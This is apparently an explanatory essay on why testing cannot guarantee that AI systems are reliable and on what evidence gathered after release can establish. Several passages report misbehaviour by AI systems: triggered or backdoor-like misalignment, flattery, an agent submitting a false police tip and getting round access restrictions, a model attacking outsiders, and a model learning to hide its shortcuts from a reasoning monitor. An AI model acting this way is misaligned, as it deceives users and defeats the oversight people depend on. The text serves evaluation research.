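A bridge engineer doesn't have to test every load. If a steel beam bends one centimetre under 20 tonnes and two centimetres under 40, it will bend about one and a half under 30. Steel responds smoothly to load, so a few tests also cover the loads between them. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this reasoning fails for software because a program's output can jump when its input barely changes. They add that failures usually come from an odd combination of events rather than from too much of a measurable quantity, such as load. A program that calculates dates may be right for 365 days and wrong on the 366th day of a leap year.

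Neural networks look more like the beam, because they calculate with numbers, and a tiny change in those numbers usually changes the result only slightly. But the customer-service agent receives words, and changing one word can change the numbers a lot. The Phi-4 result in the previous section showed that rewording a question can make a harmful answer vastly more likely.

Littlewood and Strigini add that a reliability figure measured in one environment can't be carried over to another. The same operating system is much more reliable at some sites than at others. To convert one site's figure into another's, engineers would need a measure of how demanding each site is for the software, and in 1993 they had none.

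### New mixes and new combinations

Distribution shift is a difference between the mix of situations in testing and the mix in use. In the mildest form, a known kind of request becomes more common, as requests about other people's orders do before Christmas. Testers can correct for that by reweighting their results, but they have no results to reweight for a kind of request that was missing from the tests.

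In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman, who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, describes a driverless car trained on dry roads and wet ones. Trouble on a frozen road would be unsurprising, because it is far outside the car's training. A damp road falls between the two trained conditions. A bridge engineer would feel safe between tested conditions, but the car may treat the damp road as completely dry. Koopman considers new combinations of ordinary things harder still. A pedestrian resting a hand on the pole of a stop sign and a construction worker holding a stop sign on a pole are made of the same parts, but the car should stop and then go in the first case and wait until the worker turns the sign in the second. Collecting every combination is hopeless, because only 30 yes-or-no features can combine in more than a billion ways.

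Most of these combinations are extremely rare, but they add up. Suppose 100,000 unusual kinds of request each make up one in ten million of the agent's requests. Together they account for 1% of traffic, or 10,000 requests a day. A random test of 10,000 requests would include about 100 unusual requests, nearly all of different kinds, so it would miss about 99.9% of the unusual kinds.

### Equal scores from different rules

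How a model handles a new kind of request depends on the rule it has learned, and tests may not reveal which rule that is. Underspecification means that several rules fit the training data and the tests equally well, and the training does not determine which one the model learns.

Suppose that in all the company's examples, customers who ask about someone else's order mention that person's name. One agent learns to release only the data of the customer who has logged in, while another learns to refuse whenever a request names someone else. Both pass every test. Then a customer types in a stranger's order number without a name, and the second agent releases the stranger's data. Ten million more tests like the earlier ones would not have revealed this difference between the agents.

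D'Amour, Heller and colleagues made the term widely known with *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). They trained image classifiers that differed only in the random numbers used to start training. The classifiers scored almost the same on ordinary test images but varied much more on images that had been blurred or otherwise altered.

Language models can differ in the same hidden way. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The rest were harmless. They then asked the model eight general questions, 100 times each, and got no harmful answers. The model also did as well as the original GPT-4o on a test of truthfulness. But when they changed "I feel bored on a road trip" to "I feel bored on a fishing trip", 8.7% of the answers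 were misaligned. By the rule of three, 800 independent clean answers would rule out a rate above one in 270 for the general questions, but that limit did not apply to questions about fishing.

The same happened when they mixed ordinary conversations with examples of insecure code. Even with 90% insecure code in the mix, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions. But when the model was told to format its answers as Python code, the figure was 22.3% with only 20% insecure code. After further training on 10,000 examples of good behaviour, models passed the standard questions but still misbehaved when a prompt resembled code. A developer who added such training and then repeated the standard test would think the problem was solved.

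### A lower bound on the error

How wrong can an estimate be if a model behaves badly only in a context that the tests hardly ever include? Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, proves a minimum. Let the context have probability *e* in each test and probability *d* in each real request, with *d* larger than *e*. Outside the context, the model's outputs are identical to those of a safe model. *L* is the difference in average harm per request between the context and everything else, on a scale from 0 to 1. Then for any method of estimating the risk in use from *n* random tests, the expected error, for either the safe model or the unsafe one, is at least

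(*dL*/4)(1 − *e*)ⁿ

The proof compares the safe and the unsafe model, which produce the same results when all *n* tests miss the context. This happens with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. The models' true risks differ by at least *dL*, so any estimate must be wrong by at least *dL*/2 for one of them. Because the tester can't tell which model is being tested, the estimate will be off by at least that much half the time on average. Multiplying the two halves gives the quarter in the formula.

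Suppose the context makes up one in a million test requests and one in a hundred real ones, and the company runs 10,000 tests. There is about a 1% chance that any of the tests include the context. If the agent leaks on every request in that context and on no others, *L* is 1 and it will leak 10,000 times a day. The safe agent never leaks. The formula gives a minimum expected error of 0.0025 per request, or about 2,500 leaks a day. The real minimum is almost twice that. If the tests miss the context, they give no evidence of which agent the company has. The estimate with the smallest worst-case error is then 5,000 leaks a day, which is wrong by 5,000 for either agent.

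A real company that saw no leaks in 10,000 tests would use the rule of three to claim fewer than one leak in 3,300 requests. The true rate would be 30 times higher than that limit. The company would need three million tests to have a 95% chance of encountering the context at least once. Even then, it would estimate a leak rate of about one in a million, which is 10,000 times too low, unless it also learned how common the context is in use.

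Srivastava shows that, in the worst case, testers who choose their requests cleverly do no better than testers who draw them at random. The proof scatters the dangerous requests at random among all possible ones, so no strategy finds them faster. This also makes the dangerous requests, on average, as rare in use as in the tests, and with the same numbers the minimum error shrinks to about a quarter of a leak a day. To make the dangerous requests common in use but impossible for clever testers to find, Srivastava needs a secret, such as a code that real requests carry and that nobody can compute without a key.

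### Which systems fit the proof

The proof assumes that the context is much more common in use than in tests, that testers see only outputs for requests from the test mix, and that the model behaves exactly like a safe one in every other context. The first assumption is easy to satisfy, as in Srivastava's example of a car tested with very little snow and sold to someone who lives where it snows all winter. But testers know about snow and can test it separately, so in practice the bound matters for contexts that nobody has identified.

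The second assumption fails once testers can sample real traffic. A random sample of 10,000 real requests would contain about 100 from the dangerous context, and the company would almost certainly see the leaks. The bound therefore applies mostly to new products, markets and uses, which have no logs yet.

Exact agreement outside the context is the hardest assumption to find in a real system. A model with a deliberately planted backdoor satisfies it, and so would a model that behaved well whenever it recognised a test. Dubiński and colleagues' fish model nearly satisfies it. Their GPT-4.1 models trained with insecure code fit less well, because they gave misaligned answers to up to 2.1% of the standard questions, which an alert tester might have followed up. Srivastava says that the bounds describe worst-case models and don't imply that typical trained models are like this. The bounds do,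 however, rule out any general method for turning clean test results into a guarantee for a different mix of requests.

### A result that experts did not expect

Even without such a method, experts might be able to predict from experience how a model will behave. One well-known result suggests they often can't. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o to write code with security flaws and not tell the user about them. When discussing unrelated subjects, the model then said it wanted to harm people or take over the world, although its training examples contained nothing like that. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) reports that experts surveyed before the result was published found it highly unexpected.

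How often it happens is less clear. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the original figure of 20% misaligned answers came from eight questions picked because they gave interesting results. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the figure was 6%. They reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and then tried 12 open models, training each one twice with different random seeds. Only two, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became misaligned both times. Three others became misaligned with only one of the seeds. Both runs of each of these three used the same model and training examples, so nobody could have predicted the outcome from the data alone.

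Larger models were more susceptible, and both models that showed the effect consistently had more than 200 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) fits this pattern, as it found the effect in all four models it tested: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two very large Qwen models. A company that first tried the training on a small model would probably have concluded that the training was safe.

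Schreiber and Goldstein consider the effect avoidable. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the coding task after eight of 40 training steps, before it showed any significant misalignment. In five of seven cases, they could stop training with at least 90% of the task learned and no significant misalignment. But these misalignment results again come from a standard set of prompts. When they used hostile prompts, Qwen3-235B behaved much the same whether or not they had stopped its training early.

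Small details of the data can also change the result. In the experiments of *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few examples of good behaviour seemed to realign a misaligned model almost at once, but most of this effect depended on a difference in answer length. When the lengths were matched, further training could repeatedly make the models misaligned again and then realign them. Predicting the outcome would have required knowing that answer length mattered. Predicting the overall rate of misbehaviour may also not be enough. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) found that models with similar overall rates can misbehave in quite different ways, and that a low overall rate can hide a large change in one behaviour.

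### Forecasting the effects of training

Emergent misalignment became famous partly because it was surprising, so it is weak evidence of how often experts' predictions fail in general. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured this more fairly in *Alignment Forecasting*, though for AI forecasters rather than people. They trained 17 models on 32 datasets and recorded which of 16 named failures, such as deception or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), became clearly more common. They then asked other models to forecast the results from the training data.

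Their main score, AUROC, is the chance that a forecaster rates the failure as more likely in a randomly chosen case where it appeared than in one where it didn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Seventeen leading models scored between 0.48 and 0.65. On a set with equal numbers of both outcomes, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 48.8% of the time and Claude Fable 5 was right 51.0% of the time, about the same as the 50% expected from guessing.

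A system built for the task did much better. One model inspects the dataset, and another rates how strongly and how broadly the data push towards misbehaviour. A simple statistical formula combines these ratings with how often the failure appeared in earlier experiments and how often the untrained model already shows it. The system scored 0.80 and was right about 70% of the time on stronger models and datasets that it had not seen before. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also reports that a model's internal activity before the training could be used to predict its alignment scores afterwards. By 2026, researchers could therefore partly predict a failure that had looked like a complete surprise in 2025.

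A forecaster that is wrong 30% of the time is still far from giving high confidence. It can help a developer choose which datasets to check, but it can't replace the check. Chen and colleagues measured misbehaviour with multiple-choice questions, used datasets of 1,000 examples, and listed the 16 failures in advance. They suggest that future work forecast whether a dataset will cause any misalignment at all, which would come closer to predicting failures nobody has listed.

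### What users expect from a model's successes

Customers and employees also predict a model's behaviour whenever they decide what to use it for. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people make such predictions in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*. They asked people how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly, showed them its answer to another, and then asked about the first question again. They collected almost 19,000 of these before-and-after pairs of judgements, on questions from 79 tasks. For most random pairs of questions, people didn't change their minds. When they did, the changes were regular enough for a small language model to predict them.

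A more capable model can give worse results in use because of what people expect from it. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can also do multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus, which is simpler. The second model is at least as good on every question, but a user who sees it solve a hard calculus problem will trust it with all of mathematics. If the user's questions are divided equally among the three subjects, a third of the answers will be wrong. The user of the first model sticks to arithmetic and gets no errors. When Vafa and colleagues combined their data with the abilities of real models, they found that the most capable models, such as GPT-4, could do worse than smaller ones where mistakes had serious consequences, because people were overconfident in them.

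The participants judged unnamed, hypothetical models after seeing a single answer, so regular users of a product may do better. But the assumption that success in one task carries over to similar tasks also fails in other studies. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) had language models predict one column of a table from the others. The models' accuracy varied so much with the choice of column that good results on some tasks in a field gave little confidence about others in the same field. *Can the capability of Large Language Models be described by human ability?* (2025) also found that one ability in a language model doesn't imply another, and advises users to run a new test for each new need.

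### Flattery in GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, supported their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later, and in May it published an explanation of what had gone wrong, *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy*.

The updated model had done well in OpenAI's automated tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, and the company released the model because of the good test and trial results. Among other changes, the update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks this weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

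The failure was not rare, and it occurred in ordinary conversations. Grading a few hundred of them for flattery would probably have revealed it. Running a thousand times more of the existing tests would not have, because they did not test for that behaviour. Flattery may even have improved the results of the trial with users, because people often enjoy it.

### Waymo's school buses and dark traffic lights

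In the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop sign extended. The federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation in October 2025 after a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta stopped beside such a bus and then drove around it while children were getting off. The school district in Austin, Texas, counted 19 illegal passes by late November, some of them after Waymo had updated its software. In December Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles to correct the fault with another software update.

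A stopped school bus is a foreseeable situation, but the details make it difficult. The right behaviour depends on whether the bus's stop sign is out or folded away, and the car may see the bus from the side or with the sign hidden. Koopman also warns that new training examples don't always fix such a fault, and cites a *Wired* report from March 2026 about a school district that tried, without success, to help train Waymo's cars to stop for buses. Koopman suspects that systems which learn the whole task of driving at once are harder to correct, though this is speculation.

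In the second case, a power cut on 20 December 2025 put out traffic lights across a large part of San Francisco, and some Waymo cars stopped in the streets and added to the congestion. Waymo said a few days later that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and that they crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. But a car sometimes asks a remote employee to confirm that it may go. During the power cut, so many cars asked at once that the requests piled up and some cars had to wait, even though there was no single mistake like the one in the first case.

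Such a queue can appear suddenly. Suppose 50 employees each need 20 seconds per request, so together they can answer 150 a minute. At 140 requests a minute, nobody waits long. At 200, the queue grows by 50 every minute, and after ten minutes a new request waits more than three minutes. Tests of one car at one dark traffic light could all have gone well, because the failure came from thousands of demands arriving together. A failure rate per demand doesn't account for this, since it assumes that what happens on one demand doesn't affect the others.

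### Regular patterns across new data

Test results are still often a good guide to average performance in new situations. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht and colleagues (2019) collected new test images by the same procedure as two well-known older sets. The classifiers' accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new version of one set and 3 to 15 points lower on the new version of the other, but the models that did best on the old images generally also did best on the new ones.

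Miller, Taori and colleagues extended this in *Accuracy on the Line* (2021). They plotted many models' accuracy on familiar data against their accuracy on shifted data, such as satellite photographs from later years. After a standard rescaling, the points often lay close to a straight line, so a developer could predict a new model's accuracy on the shifted data from its ordinary test score. But someone must already have tested other models on the shifted data to draw the line. The pattern also failed in some cases, including images of tissue from a different hospital.

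Language models show similar regularities. *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?* (2023) used records of earlier tests to predict scores on BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks. The predictions explained 95% of the variation in scores when the missing scores were scattered through the records, and 86% when entire model families and tasks were missing. Scores were harder to predict on tasks where ability appears suddenly as models grow.

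### Predicting success from a task's demands

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, go further and predict success on individual questions. They come close to a measure of how demanding a new environment is, which Littlewood and Strigini lacked.

Zhou and colleagues wrote 18 rating scales, each running from 0 (no demand) to "5+". Some describe abilities such as logical reasoning, others describe knowledge, and two describe how unusual a question is and how much work it takes. A language model rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks on all 18 scales. Zhou and colleagues then ran 15 models on the questions and worked out each model's ability on each scale, defined as the level at which it succeeds half the time. If a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, the model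 will probably fail because its ability on the second scale is too low.

To make the predictions, they trained a separate program for each model on the ratings and a score for how hard the answer is to guess. The averages in the table give more weight to the more accurate models. The last column is the average gap between the predicted and actual chance of success.

| Questions to predict | AUROC | Average gap |
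|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 1 percentage point |
| Questions from new tasks | 0.81 | 2 percentage points |
| Questions from new benchmarks | 0.75 | 4 percentage points |

A larger language model trained directly on the text of the questions did just as well on familiar tasks but lost more accuracy on new ones. The ratings therefore seem to capture something that applies to new tasks too.

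On new benchmarks, the predictions lost the most accuracy for models that reason at length before answering, as the strongest models now do. The best model in the study, OpenAI's o1 from 2024, already answered 84% of the questions correctly. Zhou and colleagues attribute the weaker predictions partly to having too few questions that such models get wrong, and partly to benchmarks whose demands hardly overlap. They expect a more varied set of questions to improve the predictions. The method should be useful for deciding which model to give a task to, or when to pass a question to a person.

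### From average success to rare, severe errors

These methods are much less useful for predicting rare leaks. An average gap of four percentage points is excellent for deciding whether a model will get 70% or 80% of a new set of questions right, but it is 40,000 times larger than a leak rate of one in a million. A small group of dangerous requests would also not show up in the averages that these methods predict. The fish model of Dubiński and colleagues had lost no accuracy on the truthfulness test, so anyone who judged it by that score would have expected it to behave like the original.

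The rating scales also measure how difficult a question is, and many severe errors have little to do with difficulty. In April 2025, GPT-4o was able to disagree with its users but too often agreed with them. The prompt "I feel bored on a fishing trip" would rate as easy on nearly every scale. Zhou and colleagues think others could add scales for a model's tendencies, including those that affect safety, but their own study tested only whether models answered correctly.

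Suppose the company nevertheless had a program that predicted leaks with an AUROC of 0.75, and that its scores for leaks and for harmless requests followed two bell curves of the same width. The 10% of requests with the highest scores would then contain about 37% of the leaks. This would be a poor safeguard, because at one leak a day the company would have to check 100,000 requests daily and would still miss most leaks. The program would be more useful for choosing tests, since a test drawn from that 10% would be 3.7 times as likely to reveal a leak as a random one. But training the program would require many recorded leaks, which a clean test run doesn't provide.

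## Gathering evidence after release

Once customers use a system, every request is a test drawn from the true operational profile, and some requests come from situations that nobody listed. In three days, the customer-service agent handles as many requests as it would have to pass in testing, without a failure, to support a claimed failure rate of one in a million. However, real customers suffer any failures that occur after release.

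A record of use is good evidence only under strict conditions. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, require that every failure was detected, without false alarms, and that future inputs have the same distribution as the recorded ones. A similar distribution isn't enough. For example, some programs stop doing their normal job when a certain combination of inputs switches them into maintenance mode. The recorded history probably leaves out maintenance, because nobody regards it as ordinary use. If a new user's data occasionally contain that combination, the program will occasionally fail, even if it has a long record without failures.

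### Releasing in stages

Developers often release a new system to a few users first and expand if nothing goes wrong. Strigini (2025) explains in a workshop talk why this can help so much. An assessor might be 90% sure that a system has at most one mishap in ten million missions, but fear that the rate is one in 100 if this belief is wrong. The average risk is then about one in 1,000 per mission, nearly all from the 10% chance that the belief is wrong. A system with a rate of one in 100 would almost certainly have a mishap within 1,000 missions, so after 1,000 clean missions the average risk falls to about one in seven million. If the feared rate were one in 100,000, the same missions would barely reduce the doubt.

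In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) calculate how fast a developer can expand a system's use. They work out how likely the system is to get through a set amount of further use without a mishap, given that it has had none so far, rather than trying to prove a very low failure rate.

Let *P* be the assessor's probability, before release, that the system has no fault that could cause a mishap. If it does have one, let *x* be the chance that it would have got through its past use anyway. Its chance of also getting through further use *k* times as long is then *x*ᵏ⁺¹. A system without such a fault always gets through. The probability of no mishap in the further use is therefore

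*R* = [*P* + (1 − *P*)*x*ᵏ⁺¹] / [*P* + (1 − *P*)*x*]

Nobody knows *x*, so the assessor uses the value that makes *R* smallest. That value lies between the extremes, because a very rare fault would probably cause no mishap for some time, and a common one would already have caused one. With *P* at 92% and *k* at 5, the worst value of *x* is about 0.69, and *R* is 95%. The table gives the *P* that an assessor needs for other cases.

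| Further use, compared with past use | *P* for 90% confidence | *P* for 95% confidence | *P* for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fifth as much | 26% | 50% | 86% |
| As much | 67% | 82% | 96% |
| 5 times as much | 84% | 92% | 98% |
| 10 times as much | 86% | 93% | 99% |
| 100 times as much | 89% | 95% | 99% |

As in Littlewood and Strigini's thousand-hour test, an assessor who wants to be 95% sure that a system will get through a hundred times more use than it has had so far without failing must have been about 95% sure at the start that it was free of faults. Extending use in short steps requires much less initial confidence. If the system has not failed so far, an assessor who initially gave it only an even chance of being free of faults can still be 95% sure that it will not fail during additional use equal to a fifth of its use to date.

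If the company's engineers are 92% sure that a database rule leaves the agent no way to leak, a clean pilot of 100,000 requests justifies another 500,000. If those are also clean, the total of 600,000 justifies three million more, and further clean runs justify 18 million and then 108 million. Each step carries at most a 5% chance of a leak. Before the pilot, the chance of any leak, ever, is at most the 8% chance that there is a fault, so the chances for each step don't simply add up.

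Each step covers less calendar time when more copies of the system are being deployed. In one of Bishop and colleagues' examples, five vehicles run for two years without a mishap. Those 120 vehicle-months justify 600 more, enough for the five vehicles to run for ten years. But if a factory then adds ten vehicles a month, the growing fleet uses up the 600 in about ten months. If it adds only three a month for the first year, the fleet's remaining margin of justified operation never falls below about 15 months.

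All of this depends on *P*, and engineers have been badly wrong about such beliefs. Bishop and colleagues recall that the early Space Shuttle software, despite expensive development, had a one-in-67 chance per flight of failing to start properly. A high probability of no dangerous fault is believable for a simple guard, such as a database rule or an emergency brake, but not for a language model. For complex systems, Bishop and colleagues let the assessor believe instead that the failure rate is very low, but the simple formula then works only for an early period.

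A single mishap also removes all the confidence, because it disproves the belief that there was no fault. That is too harsh for a system that is allowed to fail occasionally. An agent that leaks on one request in a million has a 10% chance of leaking within its first 100,000 requests, and a 50% chance within 700,000. After one early leak, the company can't easily tell whether it has this agent or one that is ten times worse. Once there have been many leaks, it can estimate the rate by counting them.

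### What Waymo's mileage can settle

The fullest public record of this kind comes from driverless cars. In February 2023, Waymo (2023) reported that in its first million miles without a human driver, its cars had two collisions of the sort that drivers report to the police. By June 2026, according to Waymo, its cars had driven 271.3 million such miles in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

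Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas. It counts its own crashes from the reports it must file with the federal road safety regulator, and takes the human rate from police records and mileage data. It weights the human rate towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most. The table shows how many crashes average human drivers would have had over the same distance. The counts are approximate because they come from Waymo's rounded figures.

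| Most serious result of the crash | Human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% fewer |

Waymo counts every crash in which another vehicle or person made contact with its car, whoever was at fault. The improvement varies by type of crash. Injury crashes at junctions fell by 96%, while rear-end injury crashes fell by 48%.

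Waymo raises the human rate of injury crashes because police never hear about roughly 32% of them. Without that correction, its cars would still have had about 74% fewer than human drivers. Waymo makes no correction for serious injuries, and its three serious-injury crashes are few enough for chance to matter. But even the upper bound at 95% confidence is about eight crashes, which is 87% below the human figure. A more practical weakness is that Waymo needs the police report to classify an injury as serious, and lists the severity as unknown if it can't get the report in time.

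It is not yet clear whether Waymo's cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers. At the national rate of 1.20 per 100 million miles, human drivers would have caused about 3.3 deaths over this distance. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have one death or none about 16% of the time. Waymo has passed 250 million miles, but that distance would show it is no deadlier than human drivers only if its fleet had no deaths. The company says it doesn't yet have enough miles for a statistically significant result, and it doesn't list deaths separately.

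The record also combines many versions of the software. Quartz (2026) reported a total of over 220 million miles up to March, so the cars drove about 50 million in the next three months, and no version introduced in that period could have driven more. Over 50 million miles, human drivers would have about ten crashes with a serious injury but less than one death. Waymo could therefore learn within a few months whether a new version had become as prone to serious-injury crashes as human drivers, but not whether it had become as prone to fatal ones.

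The comparison leaves out freeways, where Waymo has driven little, and none of its cities gets much snow. Analysts cited by Quartz add that the cars drive only on city roads Waymo has already mapped. Crash counts also miss dangerous driving that happens to hurt nobody, such as passing a stopped school bus. Before releasing a new version, Waymo uses other tests and analyses to decide whether it is safe enough. After release, it uses the crash data to check whether that process worked.

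### Learning by repair

Developers can also learn what to repair from failures in use. In an example from Littlewood and Strigini, engineers tried to remove the fault behind each failure during the testing of a military-style command and control program. A statistical model then estimated how long the program would run, on average, before failing again.

| Failures so far | Total test time | Estimated mean time to the next failure | Test time divided by mean time |
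|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6,380 | 289 | 22 |
| 60 | 12,560 | 393 | 32 |
| 80 | 20,567 | 490 | 42 |
| 100 | 42,015 | 776 | 54 |
| 130 | 74,364 | 1,054 | 70 |

The program kept improving, but more and more slowly. Total test time grew almost twelvefold while the mean time to failure grew less than fourfold. This result comes from one program and one model, but Littlewood and Strigini found the same pattern throughout their own work.

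The faults that cause the most failures usually show up first. If an agent handles a million requests a day, a fault that leaks data on one in 10,000 requests causes about 100 leaks a day, and engineers can start repairing it on the first day. A fault that leaks data on one in 100 million requests takes about 100 days to appear, and repairing it prevents only one leak every 100 days. Repairing faults as they appear therefore improves a poor system quickly but is a very slow way to make a good system extremely reliable.

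Engineers can learn more from rare failures by examining them together. Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models require a new form of oversight*, imagine a hospital that uses one language model to summarise hospital stays, write notes of appointments and prepare instructions for patients going home. The model occasionally leaves out information in each task, but too rarely for a team working on only one task to see a pattern. When the hospital combines the errors from all three tasks, it finds that they occur when the input is too long, and one change fixes them all.

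A repair can also make a system worse, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to how much worse. To be as confident as they were before the failure, engineers must be sure that the fix introduced no new fault. The only way Littlewood and Strigini see to learn this is to run the program for a long time without a failure. Fixing a system that learns from examples often means training it further, which can change its behaviour in situations very different from the original problem. Bishop and colleagues warn that the failure rate of such a system may just go up and down from one repair to the next.

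### What an earlier version's record is worth

Discarding all earlier evidence after every change would be wasteful, since most updates are probably improvements. Zhao and colleagues calculate how much of it an assessor can keep. In their example, a car has driven the 69 million miles without a death that an assessor needs to be 95% sure it is as safe as a human driver. The developer then updates the software. The table shows how many more miles the new version must drive without a death to support the same claim.

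| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | none |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

A doubt of only 1% adds 19 million miles to the number the new version needs. With a doubt of 20%, the new version needs more miles than the old one needed from the start. This counterintuitive result arises because the assessor has stated no direct belief about how safe the new version is, only that it is probably no worse than the old one. In the worst case that fits this belief, the old version was almost perfect and the new one falls just short of the required safety. Clean miles by the old version can't rule that out. Beyond a certain point, more of them even increase the number of miles the new version needs, because they make it more plausible that the old version was almost perfect.

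An engineer who has separate reasons to trust the new version should therefore include them in the calculation. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* cites later work in which earlier use strengthens a claim while data on the new version are scarce, provided the assessor also has some confidence that the system is free of faults. A history of steady improvement is a weaker reason. Zhao and colleagues object that a trend can't establish that the latest update is reliable, because a forecast based on the trend won't change until the new version fails.

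For language models, even 80% confidence may be too high. In the UK AI Security Institute's simulated cybersecurity scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to attack outsiders in 60% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%. This was an improvement, but it shows that the rate of a dangerous behaviour can differ by a factor of 200 between consecutive versions. Kellogg and colleagues note that customers can't always tell when a vendor has updated a model, so a company that builds on another firm's model may not know that its evidence is out of date.

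Some evidence still applies when the model is replaced. The proof that the database rule works holds as long as the rule hasn't changed. The company can also keep its measured mix of requests and turn every past leak into a test. But it has to measure the new model's failure rate again, and how precisely it can do so depends on traffic. If a new version arrives every six weeks, an agent with a million requests a day collects 42 million for each version. If none of them leaks, the rule of three gives an upper bound of one leak in 14 million requests. A small firm with 100 requests a day collects only 4,200, so even with no leaks its bound is one in 1,400.

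### The cost of finding out late

The expected number of failures before anyone reacts is the failure rate times the volume of use times the delay. If the agent leaks a customer's data on one in a million requests, handles a million requests a day, and the company finds out after 60 days, about 60 customers' data will have leaked. Much of the value of staged release comes from reducing this number. If only 1% of the traffic had gone to the new version, the expected number would be 0.6.

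Slow detection also delays the evidence. If a leak can take 60 days to detect, the company doesn't yet know whether any occurred in the last 60 days. It should leave the 60 million requests from that period out of its calculations and wait before it expands.

Anthropic had a delay of this length in its own tests. On 9 October 2026, it published a report on unintended actions by Claude models on real websites. The models had exploited software flaws on outside servers and bypassed restrictions to reach data that the owners charge for, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The false homicide tip dates from 18 July. Anthropic had told Claude Haiku 4.5 to make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

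One page about an unsolved murder had a police form for tips. The model wrote that it remembered seeing someone who matched the description near the scene, although the page didn't describe a suspect. This situation was unanticipated, even though the setting was ordinary. The model's instructions ruled out logging in, buying anything, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but not filling in forms.

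The police system marked the tip as spam, and officers didn't investigate it. According to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), Anthropic found the tip in its logs on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic then switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

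One false tip marked as spam did little harm, but the same behaviour could have continued for ten weeks without anyone noticing. The tip was already in the logs, so better record-keeping wouldn't have helped. Monitoring works only if a person or program recognises a failure in the records, and that is hardest for kinds of failure nobody expected.

### When a watched signal loses its meaning

Sometimes a monitor's numbers improve while the system gets worse. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes an example from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). It involves shortcuts, which are ways for a model to score well in training without doing the task properly. Models often mention shortcuts in their written reasoning, so a developer can look for them there. In one small training run that was not part of any product, a penalty for shortcuts also affected that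 reasoning.

By the end of the run, words associated with shortcuts appeared 61% less often in the reasoning. But the solutions showed signs of shortcuts 26% more often, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without a penalty on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. The penalty had apparently taught the model to keep taking shortcuts without writing about them.

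If the number of shortcuts grew by the same 26%, there were 1,260 at the end for every 1,000 at the start, and the number left unmentioned roughly quadrupled, from 112 to about 459. A developer who watched only the wording would still have reported a large improvement.

The people who produce a signal can also make it less reliable. Companies that test driverless cars with a human behind the wheel record disengagements, the moments when the human takes over. Disengagements per mile may fall because the car drives better. They may also fall because, as Zhao and colleagues point out, drivers pay less attention and trust the car more as it improves, so they may miss dangers they would once have noticed. Using the figure as a measure of safety also gives companies a reason to reduce disengagements instead of accidents.

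The customer-service company would run the same risk if it trained each new version of the agent to avoid setting off the leak detector. The agent might stop leaking, or it might leak only in forms the detector misses, and the number of alarms would fall either way. The company should keep at least one check out of training, such as having people regularly search the logs, and investigate if the results begin to disagree with the detector's.

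### Which failures use can correct

Most failures of AI systems are small, visible and correctable, and few methods work better for these than learning from use. OpenAI's tests missed the flattery in an update to GPT-4o, but the company began withdrawing the update three days after its release. Waymo's 271 million miles include combinations of weather, traffic and human behaviour that no test designer would have listed. Refusing to learn from use also does harm if the alternative is human drivers who injure more people.

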